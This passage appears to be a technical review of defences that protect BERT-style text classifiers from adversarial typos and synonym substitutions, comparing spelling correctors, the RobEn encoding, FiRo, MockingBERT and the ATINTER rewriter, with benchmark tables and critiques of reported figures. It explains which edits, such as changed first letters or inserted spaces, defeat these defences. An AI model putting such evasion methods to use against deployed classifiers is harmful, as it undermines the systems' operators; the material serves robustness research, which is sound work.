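With one swap on SNLI, MT-DNN's accuracy fell further than BERT's and ended lower (55.0% against 59.2%), although Murali writes that MT-DNN's drops were smaller than BERT's on both datasets. His text also gives the third drop in MT-DNN's column as 16.67, but the scores in his table give 16.17.

The SNLI figures for MT-DNN are odd in another way. The first swap lowered its score by 36.6 points and the second by only 5.4 more, while the second swap lowered BERT's score by another 19.3. If both swaps are random, there is no obvious reason for MT-DNN's losses to level off. The one-swap score may be too low, in which case the 89% recovery figure is too high. Murali reports neither repeated runs nor the number of test examples, so it's hard to tell.

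MT-DNN's clean scores raise a similar doubt. The scores, 91.6% and 95.0%, are identical to the test scores that Liu and colleagues published for the larger version of their model. Murali may have reproduced both exactly. But if he took them from the earlier paper and attacked a model he had trained himself, part of each drop in score could be due to differences between the two models.

In the abstract, he credits Liu and colleagues with showing that MT-DNN is 1.1 to 1.5 points more robust than BERT. Those numbers equal the differences in clean accuracy in his table, so they are not evidence of robustness to typos. Developers can also use multi-task and adversarial training separately. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) compares the two on standard GLUE tasks, and which one helped more depended on the task. Multi-task training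 raised BERT's score on RTE from 63.5 to 79.1, and adversarial training raised it to 71.2. On MRPC, multi-task training barely changed the score (89.0 to 89.2), while adversarial training raised it to 91.3.

### Words missing from the list

Murali lists six sentence pairs that MT-DNN still misclassified with the corrector in place. He writes that most of the errors involved misspelled domain-specific words, such as "gases" and "photosynthesis". One pair begins "During pohtosynthesis, sunlight changes water and carbon dioxide into glucose and oxygen".

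The corrector's fixed word list can produce this failure. If "photosynthesis" is not on the list, the corrector can only pick another word or mark the word as unknown, even when the letters make the right word clear.

The corrector's vocabulary lacks some words even in its own domain. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that the 10,000 most frequent words cover about 95% of the running words in their Penn Treebank training text. Science sentences probably contain more words that are rare in newspapers, and the answer often depends on them. A model that can't recognise "photosynthesis", for example, can hardly tell whether a sentence about it follows from another.

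Fine-tuning on science text could teach the corrector how often listed words occur in the new domain, but it still couldn't output "photosynthesis" because that word isn't on its list. The developer would also have to add domain words to the list or, as Pruthi and colleagues did, use a fallback with a longer list.

Mixed-task pretraining might have helped, since one GLUE task (QNLI) uses questions and passages from Wikipedia. However, a list of the 10,000 most frequent words would mostly reflect MNLI and QQP, which make up most of the mix, so it could still leave out a word like "photosynthesis".

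Murali's evidence for his diagnosis is thin. He does not count the errors by type. The misspelled words in his three SNLI examples are "packages", "white", "shirt" and "podium", which are not specialist terms. He also doesn't say whether the system classified the six example pairs correctly before the attack. The defended system got 8.5% of SNLI pairs wrong on clean text and 12.6% wrong after one swap. If the pairs it got wrong on clean text were also wrong after the swap, about two thirds of its failures under attack were not caused by the swap. On SciTail the share would be about half.

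Large language models have no such word list, but they too can replace specialist terms. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a speech recognition study, Gemini 2.5 Flash revised its own draft transcripts without access to the audio. The share of domain terms in the output fell from 69.0% to 66.1%, and word errors rose in all ten domains, by 1.7 to 4.0 per hundred words. When the model could use the audio, the share was 69.3%. However, text-only correction of another system's transcripts raised the share by 2.0 percentage points. These figures come from synthetic speech and have no confidence intervals.

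*3-Key-Input* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o, which had to guess sentences typed on only three keys. The model tended to replace technical terms with common words, for example "quantum" with "system". This task is much harder than correcting a typo, since each key could stand for many letters. One suggested remedy is to give the model a list of domain terms, which resembles adding words to a ScRNN's list.

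### Where the remaining loss could come from

Random swaps are an easy test for this corrector because the program making them does not search for edits that harm either MT-DNN alone or the whole system, and because the ScRNN encodes "gmae" and "game" identically.

This design handles other edits less well than swaps. With pass-through as the fallback, Pruthi and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy on film reviews at 85.5% after the most damaging inner swap and 70.4% after the most damaging added letter. Murali's program could also delete or insert characters, but he reports results only for swaps.

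If inner swaps don't affect the encoding, something else must have caused the defended system's remaining loss of 4 to 6 points of accuracy. Confusion between words such as "form" and "from" is an unlikely cause. The network also confuses these words when they are spelled correctly, so the mistakes would lower clean accuracy just as much. Murali does not investigate the cause, and the two explanations below are inferences from the corrector's design.

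One is that the system passed unknown words through unchanged. Murali does not say which fallback he used. If the system had replaced every unknown word with the same marker, the swap in "pohtosynthesis" would have done no harm. The results of Pruthi and colleagues for BERT on film reviews show how much the fallback matters when the attacker may only swap inner letters:

| Fallback | Clean | One swap | Two swaps |
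|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 89.8 | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| Background model | 89.3 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Neutral word | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.3 |

With pass-through, BERT lost 4.3 points to one swap and 5.9 to two, close to the losses that remained in Murali's experiment. Pass-through would also explain why his corrector lowered scores so little on clean text, since correctly spelled words that are not on the list would reach MT-DNN unchanged. But the similar losses may be a coincidence, because Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging swap, and random swaps should do less harm.

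The other possible cause is swaps that move a word's first or last letter. Murali justifies the attack by noting that people can read jumbled words if those letters stay in place, but his description of the attack doesn't require them to. Ten of the twelve misspellings he prints move only inner letters; the exceptions are "rae" for "are" and "shitr" for "shirt". "Shitr" ends in "r", so its encoding differs from that of "shirt" and the corrector may choose another word.

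Such swaps would be common if the program picked positions evenly. In one of his examples, "A soccer game with multiple males playing", 12 of the 28 possible swaps within words move a first or last letter.

A different encoding could reduce this weakness. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested a version that counts the last letter together with the inner ones, so that "shitr" and "shirt" get the same encoding. It restored 98.68% of words jumbled in this way, while the standard version restored 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters. A version that ignored the order of all letters restored 96.79% of fully jumbled words. But more real words then share an encoding, such as "quiet" and "quite". These accuracies cover only words on the list, so neither version would help with "photosynthesis".

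### How much damage one swap does

Without a corrector, BERT lost about 30 points on each benchmark after one random swap in Murali's experiment, a surprisingly large loss for a random edit. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, which has the same three-way choice as SNLI. They then misspelled one random word in the second sentence of each pair, by swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. BERT's accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 86.0% to 79.5%.

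Differences in the data and models could explain some of this gap. SNLI's sentences are short, so one typo affects a larger share of the words, and Murali's swaps could fall in either sentence. The spelling test that Aspillaga and colleagues used comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), where it lowered the scores of six older networks by 3 to 23 points. Sensitivity also depends on the task, since a single typo harmed BERT far more in question answering than in sentiment classification in *Adv-BERT*'s experiments.

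Even so, a fivefold difference is hard to explain this way. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for the single most damaging inner swap in each film review, BERT lost 26.2 points, less than it lost to Murali's random swaps.

BERT's score of 43.6% on SciTail after two swaps is also suspicious. SciTail has only two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Random typos can reduce a model to guessing, but they shouldn't make it wrong more often than right unless they push it towards the less common answer. A program that kept only the swaps that fooled the model could produce such a score. In his introduction, Murali describes combining swaps "so that the text is falsely classified", which sounds like a search, but his later description mentions only random positions.

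The uncertainty affects the recovery figures. Suppose that one random swap had lowered MT-DNN's SNLI score by only 6.5 points, as it did BERT's score on MNLI, and that the defended system had still scored 87.4%. The corrector would then have recovered 2.3 of the 6.5 points, or 35% instead of 89%.

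## One fixed encoding reused across six tasks

Murali's results depend on how much damage one or two random swaps happened to do. Jones and colleagues instead allowed a typo in every word and calculated how their defence performs on the worst permitted version of each text. The defence, RobEn (short for "robust encodings"), is domain-agnostic. They built it from a general word list and used it unchanged on six GLUE tasks. RobEn gives a word and most or all of its typos the same token, without trying to work out which word the writer meant.

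### From words to shared tokens

A fixed function α turns a text x into an encoding, and an ordinary classifier g reads the encoding and produces the answer f(x):

f(x) = g(α(x))

The function handles each word separately and ignores its neighbours. To build it, Jones and colleagues took the 100,000 most frequent words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English that also appear in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. They sorted these words into clusters and gave each cluster one token, its most frequent word, so that BERT still receives words it knows. The function then treats an incoming word in one of three ways:

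- A word on the list becomes its cluster's token.
- A word that is not on the list but could be a typo of listed words becomes the token of the most frequent of those words.
- Any other word becomes the token that BERT uses for a hidden word.

A typo here is a single added, dropped or replaced letter, or one swap of two neighbouring letters. The word's first and last letters must stay the same.

### Stability and fidelity

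Choosing the clusters is the difficult part. "Aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with a missing one. If "at" and "aunt" have different tokens, "aut" can match only one of them, and an attacker can change the other word's token by misspelling it as "aut". Putting both words in one cluster prevents this, but the classifier can no longer distinguish them.

Jones and colleagues call the two competing goals stability and fidelity. An encoding is stable if a word's typos all get the same token as the word. For a set of clusters C:

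Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Here ρ(w) is the word's share of running text, and |B(w)| is the number of different tokens that the word and its typos can map to. The best possible score is −1, when every word maps to the same token as all its typos.

Fidelity measures how well the encoding keeps different words apart:

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

The vector v(w) has a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else. μ(w) is the average of these vectors over the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. A word alone in its cluster adds no penalty. Merging a frequent word with a rare one adds little, because the classifier learns to treat their token as the frequent word and makes mistakes mainly on the few texts that contain the rare one. Merging two frequent words adds a large penalty.

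A setting γ between 0 and 1 balances the two goals:

Φ(C) = γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C)

Jones and colleagues write in places that they minimise Φ, but with these minus signs a good set of clusters has a high Φ.

They illustrate the conflict with a few words, including "at", "about", "aunt" and "abet". "At" shares typos with "aunt" ("aut") and with "abet" ("aet"), and "abet" shares "abot" with "about". Suppose these four words were the whole vocabulary and made up 60% ("at"), 36% ("about"), 3% ("aunt") and 1% ("abet") of running text. These frequencies are invented, but the scores follow from the formulas, with γ at 0.3:

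| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four words together | −1.00 | −0.509 | −0.853 |
| Each word alone | −1.06 | 0 | −0.742 |
| "At", "aunt" and "abet" together, "about" alone | −1.01 | −0.076 | −0.730 |

A single cluster is perfectly stable but merges "at" with "about", the two most frequent words. If each word has its own cluster, "aunt" can become two different tokens and "abet" four. In the last row, only "abet" is still unstable, and it is so rare that this hardly matters.

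The researchers built two versions of the encoding. Connected-component clustering puts any two words that share a typo in the same cluster, which maximises stability. It also groups some words that have no typo in common, such as "at" and "about", because both share a typo with "abet". Agglomerative clustering starts with each word in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union raises Φ most, and stops when no merge would raise it.

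Setting γ to 0 gives the connected-component clusters, and setting it to 1 leaves every word unchanged. On SST-2, raising γ increased both clean accuracy and the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy, so worst-case accuracy rose and then fell. Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the highest worst-case accuracy on held-out film reviews, so one setting of their general encoding was fitted to a single domain.

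### Checking every misspelled version

An SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷ permitted misspelled versions on average, but only a few encodings. Because the function handles each word separately, a program can list the possible tokens for each word and combine the lists. If the words in a four-word sentence have one, one, two and three possible tokens, the sentence has 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 possible encodings. The program can find the worst case by running the classifier on only those six.

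With agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 reviews have a single encoding, so no permitted typo can change the classifier's answer on them. The share is 25% on RTE and averages 46% over the six tasks. Connected-component clusters raise the average to 62%. They don't reach 100% because texts contain words that are not on the list, and different misspellings of such a word can resemble different listed words. For the 0.009% of texts with more than 10,000 encodings, the researchers assumed that the attacker succeeds.

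This shortcut doesn't work for a ScRNN, which reads each word in context. A typo in one word can change what the corrector outputs for another, so each word's possible outputs can't be listed separately.

### Results on six GLUE tasks

Jones and colleagues compared RobEn with three baselines: BERT alone, BERT with data augmentation, and BERT with the ScRNN corrector. The augmentation added four randomly misspelled copies of each training example. The corrector used the neutral word "a" as its fallback. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

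Clean accuracy:

| System | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 93.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 71.1 | 86.2 |
| Data augmentation | 92.2 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| ScRNN corrector | 89.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| RobEn, connected components | 80.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 52.7 | 72.7 |
| RobEn, agglomerative | 83.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 | 76.1 |

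Accuracy with up to one typo in every word:

| System | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone (search) | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Data augmentation (search) | 17.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| ScRNN corrector (search) | 53.2 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| RobEn, connected components (worst case) | 80.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 70.0 |
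| RobEn, agglomerative (worst case) | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 71.3 |

The search goes through a text one word at a time, keeping the five most damaging versions so far. It tries only a few typos per word, so the true worst-case scores for the first three systems are probably much lower. RobEn's scores are exact and still twice as high on average as the corrector's. The agglomerative version scored 73.4 under the same search as the others, a recovery of 84%, compared with 36% for the corrector and 7% for data augmentation.

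The agglomerative encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by an average of 10.1 points, with drops ranging from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. If every attack were as strong as this search, RobEn would be more accurate overall than BERT alone once about 13% of inputs were attacked.

On RTE, RobEn's worst-case accuracy of 49.8% is no better than always giving the more common answer. RTE has two possible answers, so that strategy would score at least 50%, and no typo could affect it.

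On the four tasks with large training sets, the domain-specific correctors, trained on each task's own text, preserved more clean accuracy than the general-purpose RobEn. RobEn preserved more on MRPC and RTE, which have the smallest training sets. A corrector may not learn enough words from a few thousand examples, whereas RobEn's word list is the same size for every task. But the two defences differ in much more than their training text, so this is only a plausible explanation.

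### Why the corrector did better in its own paper

Pruthi and colleagues reported 75.0% accuracy on film reviews for the same type of corrector with the same fallback, compared with 53.2% here. The main difference is that they allowed only one or two edits per review. The later paper allowed a wider range of edits, but by its count, an attacker limited to changing two words could still produce only about 5 million versions of an average review.

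Jones and colleagues also dropped the 2019 limits on editing short and very common words, and let the attacker replace an inner letter with any other. This attack was much harsher. It reduced undefended BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 8.7%, compared with 24.6% after two edits in 2019.

Letting an attacker edit every word instead of just one is especially harmful to a corrector that makes occasional mistakes, because the attacker can combine several mistakes rather than having to find one that changes the answer by itself. The drop was larger on MRPC, from 82.5% in the 2019 test to 30.1%, perhaps because a pair of sentences gives the attacker more words to edit.

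RobEn's worst-case accuracy stops falling much sooner. On each of the six tasks, an attacker who may change four words can do as much damage as one who may change every word. On SST-2, RobEn's worst-case accuracy with a typo in every word (80.7%) is higher than the corrector's accuracy after a single typo in the 2019 experiment. However, the corrector's clean accuracy in that experiment was 88.3%, about five points above RobEn's, even though its BERT was slightly weaker to begin with.

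### What the encoding may discard

The encoding is the same for every task, but different tasks need different information. In an arithmetic example from Jones and colleagues, 2 and 6 can share a token if the task is to find the remainder after dividing by 2, because the answer is 0 for both. If the divisor is 3, they need different tokens, because the remainders are 2 and 0. A designer who doesn't know the task can't tell which distinctions are safe to drop, so the fidelity formula penalises every merger according to word frequency alone.

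The frequencies come from a general collection of American English, which Jones and colleagues assume is close enough to the text of many tasks. In a specialised domain, a word that is rare in general English may be common and important, yet under the formula, merging it with a more frequent word would count as nearly harmless. The six GLUE tasks are a weak test of this assumption because most of their text is ordinary English.

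A developer has to train each task's classifier on encoded text, so they can't put RobEn in front of an existing model as they could with a corrector.

How much information is lost also depends on which typos the encoding covers. For an attack that only rearranges a word's inner letters, Jones and colleagues built connected-component clusters in which words share a token only if they have the same first letter, last letter and set of inner letters. Few words do, so clean accuracy averaged 81.4%, only 4.8 points below BERT's. No permitted rearrangement can change a word's cluster, so worst-case accuracy was also 81.4%. BERT without the encoding fell to 15.7% under a search for harmful rearrangements.

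### When "host" becomes "heart"

*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) criticises RobEn for merging unrelated words. In a news sentence about the television presenter Alex Trebek, RobEn changed "host" to "heart", "minor heart attack" to "mother heart attack", "Trebek" to "think" and "Los Angeles" to "less angeles". "Host" and "heart" have no one-edit typo in common, but each shares one with "heat", so a chain of mergers could have joined them.

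Nguyen and Chen measured fidelity as the share of words that come out identical to the original, averaged over clean and misspelled versions of the GLUE texts. RobEn scored 0.678, and a ScRNN that marks unknown words scored 0.863. This measure is somewhat unfair to RobEn, because a classifier trained on the encodings can learn that "heart" sometimes means "host", although it still has to guess which word was in a particular text.

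Their alternative, FiRo, also starts from the 100,000-word list and one-edit neighbours, but it uses context to choose between them. For each incoming word, it collects the listed words within one edit, always fewer than 100. It represents the incoming word by its letters, much as a ScRNN does, and mixes this vector h with those of the words on either side:

context vector = α · h(word) + ½(1 − α) · (h(previous word) + h(next word))

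Here α is a weight learned in training, not RobEn's encoding function. FiRo outputs the candidate whose vector best matches the result. Because it uses only one word of context on each side, a typo elsewhere can't affect the choice. Fidelity rose to 0.910. FiRo outputs ordinary text, so it can work with a classifier that was never trained on its output. Nguyen and Chen found that fine-tuning BERT on that output made little difference.

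FiRo had higher average accuracy than RobEn on the six GLUE tasks when the attack targeted BERT alone. Under an adaptive attack, FiRo did better when few words were altered, but RobEn did better when the attack could alter more than three to five words, depending on how the researchers fine-tuned BERT. RobEn did poorly at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, where turning "Trebek" into "think" is a serious error. FiRo did better on this task at every level of noise, but the researchers ran this test only with attacks on BERT alone.

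FiRo, trained on GLUE text with synthetic typos, had an F1 score of 0.487 on real typos from GitHub software projects. F1 combines the share of corrections that were right with the share of typos fixed. A ScRNN with pass-through, trained on the same text, scored 0.302. FiRo's advantage carried over to a new domain, but it fixed fewer than half of the typos.

### Tests outside the original rules

RobEn's guarantee covers only the typos its designers listed. In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) also let the attacker add and remove spaces. They fine-tuned BERT on text from both versions of the encoding, then attacked up to ten words in each of 500 texts per dataset. The Yelp dataset contains reviews of businesses. Their own defence, also called MockingBERT, is a network that reads characters and replaces BERT's tokeniser, and they trained it on a collection of books, without text from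 the protected datasets. The table gives accuracy for the agglomerative version of RobEn.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Typos in words | Typos and spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| SST-2 | RobEn | 75.8 | 72.6 | 33.8 |
| SST-2 | MockingBERT | 86.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| IMDB | None | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| IMDB | RobEn | 78.6 | 72.0 | 53.8 |
| IMDB | MockingBERT | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
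| Yelp | None | 95.2 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Yelp | RobEn | 90.4 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Yelp | MockingBERT | 95.2 | 88.6 | 89.8 |

Against typos inside words, RobEn's recovery was almost the same on business reviews (63%) and SST-2's film reviews (62%), which supports the claim that one encoding can serve several domains. Recovery on IMDB was 42%. When the attacker could also edit spaces, BERT was less accurate with RobEn than with no defence on both film-review datasets. RobEn treats anything between two spaces as a word, so if "miserable" is split, it encodes the two fragments separately. Space edits hardly affected MockingBERT, which had been trained on examples with added and missing spaces.

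In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested RobEn and the ScRNN corrector on SST-2 with a stronger search that makes up to ten edits per review. They began with the usual limits and lifted them one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified reviews for which the attack changed the answer.

| Limit lifted | RobEn | ScRNN corrector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 70.34 |
| No edits to words under four letters | 0.96 | 74.61 |
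| One edit per word | 5.46 | 74.09 |
| Last letter stays | 71.72 | 93.91 |
| First letter stays | 88.93 | 98.58 |
| Lowercase English letters only | 98.09 | 99.22 |
| All of these | 100 | 100 |

This independent test confirms RobEn's advantage when attackers stay within the limits. RobEn's accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 83.9% to about 83.1%, while the corrector's fell from 88.5% to about 26%. But an attacker who is allowed to change a first letter or insert a space or a digit can defeat RobEn on nearly every review. People can usually still read a review with one such change, so attackers have little reason to stay within the limits.

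A developer could rebuild the clusters to cover more kinds of edits. But more words would then share a typo, so the encoding would have to merge more of them or become less stable. For example, if first letters could change, "host" would share typos with "most" and "cost".

Guarantees without these limits are possible, but so far they hold for far fewer texts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers attacks that add, drop or replace any character anywhere in the text. The method calculates an upper bound G on how much one edit can change the gap between the classifier's score for the right answer and its score for any other answer. If that gap is m, no attack with m/G edits or fewer can make another answer win. On AG News, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 38.80% of texts after one edit and 13.93% after two. It works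 only for convolutional networks, a simpler type of classifier than BERT, and the developer has to train each one to keep G small.

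## A rewriter trained on one dataset and moved to others

The ScRNN and RobEn target misspellings, so they are of little use against TextFooler's synonyms. *RTD-Guard* (2026) treats word replacement as the main practical threat to text classifiers, partly because spellcheckers can often filter out typos. That may overestimate spellcheckers, since the one Pruthi and colleagues tested recovered only about half the accuracy lost to typos.

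In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), Gupta, Blum and colleagues developed ATINTER, a defence against word replacement that uses a language model to rewrite each text before it is classified. They trained rewriters on individual datasets, then used the one trained on film reviews (SST-2) on other datasets without retraining. This allows a direct comparison between a domain-specific defence and the same kind of defence outside its domain.

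### Learning to reverse an attack

The rewriter starts out as T5, a Google language model that takes one text as input and writes another as output. To teach it what attacks look like, the researchers ran TextFooler on a dataset's training texts. TextFooler replaces one word at a time, so each attack leaves a series of altered versions. Suppose it attacks "a funny and gentle portrait" by first changing "funny" to "comical" and then "gentle" to "docile". The rewriter learns from two kinds of pairs:

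- An altered text is the input, and an earlier version is the output to aim for. "A comical and gentle portrait" should become "a funny and gentle portrait", and the second replacement supplies another pair.
- An unaltered text is both the input and the output.

The second kind teaches the rewriter to leave ordinary text unchanged. On SST-2, ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the best earlier defence that Gupta and colleagues tested. RobEn lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points on the same benchmark, although RobEn defends against different attacks.

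Unlike a ScRNN, T5 has no fixed word list. It builds words from subword tokens, so it could write "photosynthesis" even if the word never occurred in the rewriter's training pairs. But undoing a synonym attack is harder than correcting a typo, because a substitute such as "docile" is an ordinary word that the writer might have chosen. The rewriter has to use context, and the kinds of replacements that TextFooler tends to make, to infer whether a word is original. Frequency is one clue, because attacks usually replace words with less frequent synonyms, as Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) point out in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*.

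TextFooler needs a classifier to query and the correct label for each text. To make training pairs for a new dataset, a developer therefore needs labelled examples, a trained classifier and enough computing time to attack it thousands of times. A rewriter that works on new datasets without retraining would avoid this work.

### What the scores measure

Gupta and colleagues report "adversarial accuracy", which they define as 100 minus the attack's success rate. The success rate covers only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, whereas attacked accuracy covers all texts. The two are related as follows, with the success rate as a fraction:

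attacked accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

One classifier in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, which fell to 50.3% under an attack with a 36.2% success rate. But its adversarial accuracy by Gupta and colleagues' definition would be 63.8%.

The difference is largest for classifiers that make many mistakes on clean text. In ATINTER's experiments, the SampleShielder defence had an adversarial accuracy of 41.7 on MNLI under the BAE attack, slightly higher than its clean accuracy of 41.4%. An attack that only targets correctly classified texts can't raise accuracy, so the two numbers must be on different scales.

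These scores therefore can't be compared directly with the attacked accuracies of other defences, and the recovery formula needs a small change. If no attack succeeds, adversarial accuracy is 100, so 100 takes the place of clean accuracy:

recovery = (defended − undefended) / (100 − undefended)

This gives the same result as the original formula when a defence leaves clean accuracy unchanged, because clean accuracy multiplies every term and cancels out. For the results below, each percentage point by which the rewriter reduces clean accuracy would lower recovery by less than one percentage point.

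### Film reviews, news and sentence pairs

The table shows adversarial accuracy under TextFooler with no defence, with a rewriter trained on the same dataset, and with the rewriter from SST-2.

| Dataset | No defence | Same-dataset rewriter | Recovery | SST-2 rewriter | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.7 | 21.1 | 12% | 29.3 | 21% |
| AG News | 18.2 | 73.0 | 67% | 30.8 | 15% |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 16.1 | 15% | 2.8 | 2% |

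On MR, the rewriter trained on SST-2 did better than the one trained on MR itself. The two datasets have nearly the same domain and task, but Bao and colleagues count about 9,000 training examples in MR and 67,000 in SST-2, so the SST-2 rewriter could learn from many more attacks. Its recovery was about the same on MR (21%) as on SST-2 (20%), which suggests that the move did not hurt its performance and that the MR rewriter had too little training data.

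The difference in data is smaller than these counts suggest, since most of SST-2's training examples are phrases cut from longer sentences. The two datasets also overlap, because SST's creators split the review excerpts in MR into 11,855 sentences and put 8,544 of them in the training set. If MR's test sentences are spread evenly over that split, up to seven in ten could have been in the SST-2 rewriter's training data, either whole or as phrases. Gupta and colleagues don't report checking for this overlap, so the result on MR may partly reflect memorised reviews, since a model can more easily restore a sentence it has already learned to write. Training a rewriter on only 9,000 SST-2 examples, none from MR's test set, would show how much of the advantage comes from the amount of data.

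On AG News, the SST-2 rewriter raised adversarial accuracy by 12.6 points, less than a quarter of the 54.8-point gain from the rewriter trained on AG News. Several differences between the datasets may explain the gap. News has a different vocabulary, and TextFooler attacks different kinds of words in it. In a film review it often picks words like "dull" or "charming", while in a news item it is more likely to pick words that indicate the topic, such as "shares" or "striker". Sentiment attacks give a rewriter little training in restoring topic words. AG News articles are also about twice as long as SST-2 sentences.

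On MNLI, the SST-2 rewriter gained almost nothing, and the rewriter trained on MNLI itself gained only 15 points. The task itself may be the problem. In a short sentence pair, one word can decide the answer, and if the altered sentence is just as plausible as the original, it contains little that would lead the rewriter to change it. A topic classifier can draw on many words, so restoring a few of them may be enough to correct its answer. Some of the "successful" attacks on MNLI may also have changed the correct answer. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the result, since MNLI has the largest training set of the four.

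Moving the rewriter to AG News or MNLI changes both the domain and the task. Moving a rewriter from film reviews to business reviews, or from SNLI to MNLI, would test a change of domain alone.

### Wikipedia before film reviews

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether general training helps. They took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced random words, and trained T5 to restore the originals. This step needs no labels and no classifier to attack, so a developer could do it once and reuse the rewriter for any task. They then used SST-2 to compare rewriters with and without this pretraining, again under TextFooler attacks.

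| Rewriter's training | Adversarial accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 4.8 | – |
| Wikipedia only | 9.6 | 5% |
| SST-2 attacks only | 24.0 | 20% |
| Wikipedia, then SST-2 attacks | 26.5 | 23% |

Training on Wikipedia alone raised the score by 4.8 points, a quarter of the 19.2 points gained from training on SST-2 attacks alone. Training on Wikipedia before the SST-2 attacks added only 2.5 points. If the test used SST-2's development set of 872 sentences, a 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

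This experiment includes the general version both before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that NeuSpell lacked. But the Wikipedia text comes from a different domain than the SST-2 attacks, and its replacements are random rather than chosen to mislead a classifier. Either difference could explain the Wikipedia-only rewriter's low score. TextFooler attacks on news articles would have tested the effect of domain more cleanly, and random replacements in film reviews would have done the same for the type of attack.

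The result is also relevant to Murali's proposal to pretrain a corrector on many tasks and then fine-tune it on one. The rewriter that scored highest was likewise trained on general text first and the target dataset second. However, the Wikipedia stage involved no tasks. Mixed-task pretraining would train the rewriter on attacks against sentiment, topic and inference classifiers together, and could teach it which words attackers replace in each. The small gain from randomly altered encyclopaedia sentences is weak evidence about whether that would work.

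The pretraining comparison covers only SST-2, which has plenty of training data. General pretraining might help a rewriter more on a small dataset like MR, since MT-DNN gained most from multi-task training where examples were scarce. It might also improve the SST-2 rewriter's weak results on AG News.

Even the rewriter trained only on SST-2 attacks started from T5, which Google had already trained to fill in gaps in a huge collection of web text. Google also trained T5's first release on a mixture of labelled tasks, including those in GLUE. The 2.5 points are therefore the benefit of adding another 100,000 general sentences to a model already trained on far more text. To measure the benefit of general pretraining as a whole, the researchers would have had to train a rewriter from scratch, which they did not do.

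### Other classifiers and other attacks

Gupta and colleagues also placed ATINTER in front of classifiers other than the one whose attacks it was trained on, and it made them more robust without retraining. This transfer is much easier than the one to AG News, because classifiers trained on the same dataset probably rely on many of the same words, so attacks on them should look alike.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues later tested ATINTER independently in *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025), as a baseline for their own defence. They used it to protect BERT on SST-2 and RoBERTa on AG News. RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Facebook trained on more data. They tested four attacks, including PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms as TextFooler does, and TextBugger, which mixes word replacements with character edits. The table shows accuracy on the attacked texts and recovery, calculated with the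 original formula from clean accuracies of 91.7% on SST-2 and 94.6% on AG News.

| Attack | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, ATINTER | Recovery | AG News, no defence | AG News, ATINTER | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 15.5 | 26.4 | 14% | 32.9 | 43.7 | 18% |
| PWWS | 12.3 | 24.9 | 16% | 41.5 | 63.5 | 41% |
| TextBugger | 27.4 | 41.9 | 22% | 43.0 | 65.0 | 43% |
| TextFooler | 4.7 | 24.2 | 22% | 17.3 | 74.4 | 74% |

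The TextFooler results are close to the original ones for rewriters trained and tested on the same dataset (20% on SST-2 and 67% on AG News). Jiang and colleagues don't say which version of ATINTER they used on AG News, but one trained on SST-2 would presumably have done much worse.

The AG News rewriter was less effective against other attacks. It recovered 74% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler but only 41% of the accuracy lost to PWWS, although both attacks replace words with synonyms. It recovered 18% of the accuracy lost to DeepWordBug, which misspells words. ATINTER's effectiveness therefore depends on the attack it learned from as well as on the dataset. Recovery on SST-2 had less room to fall because it was low under every attack.

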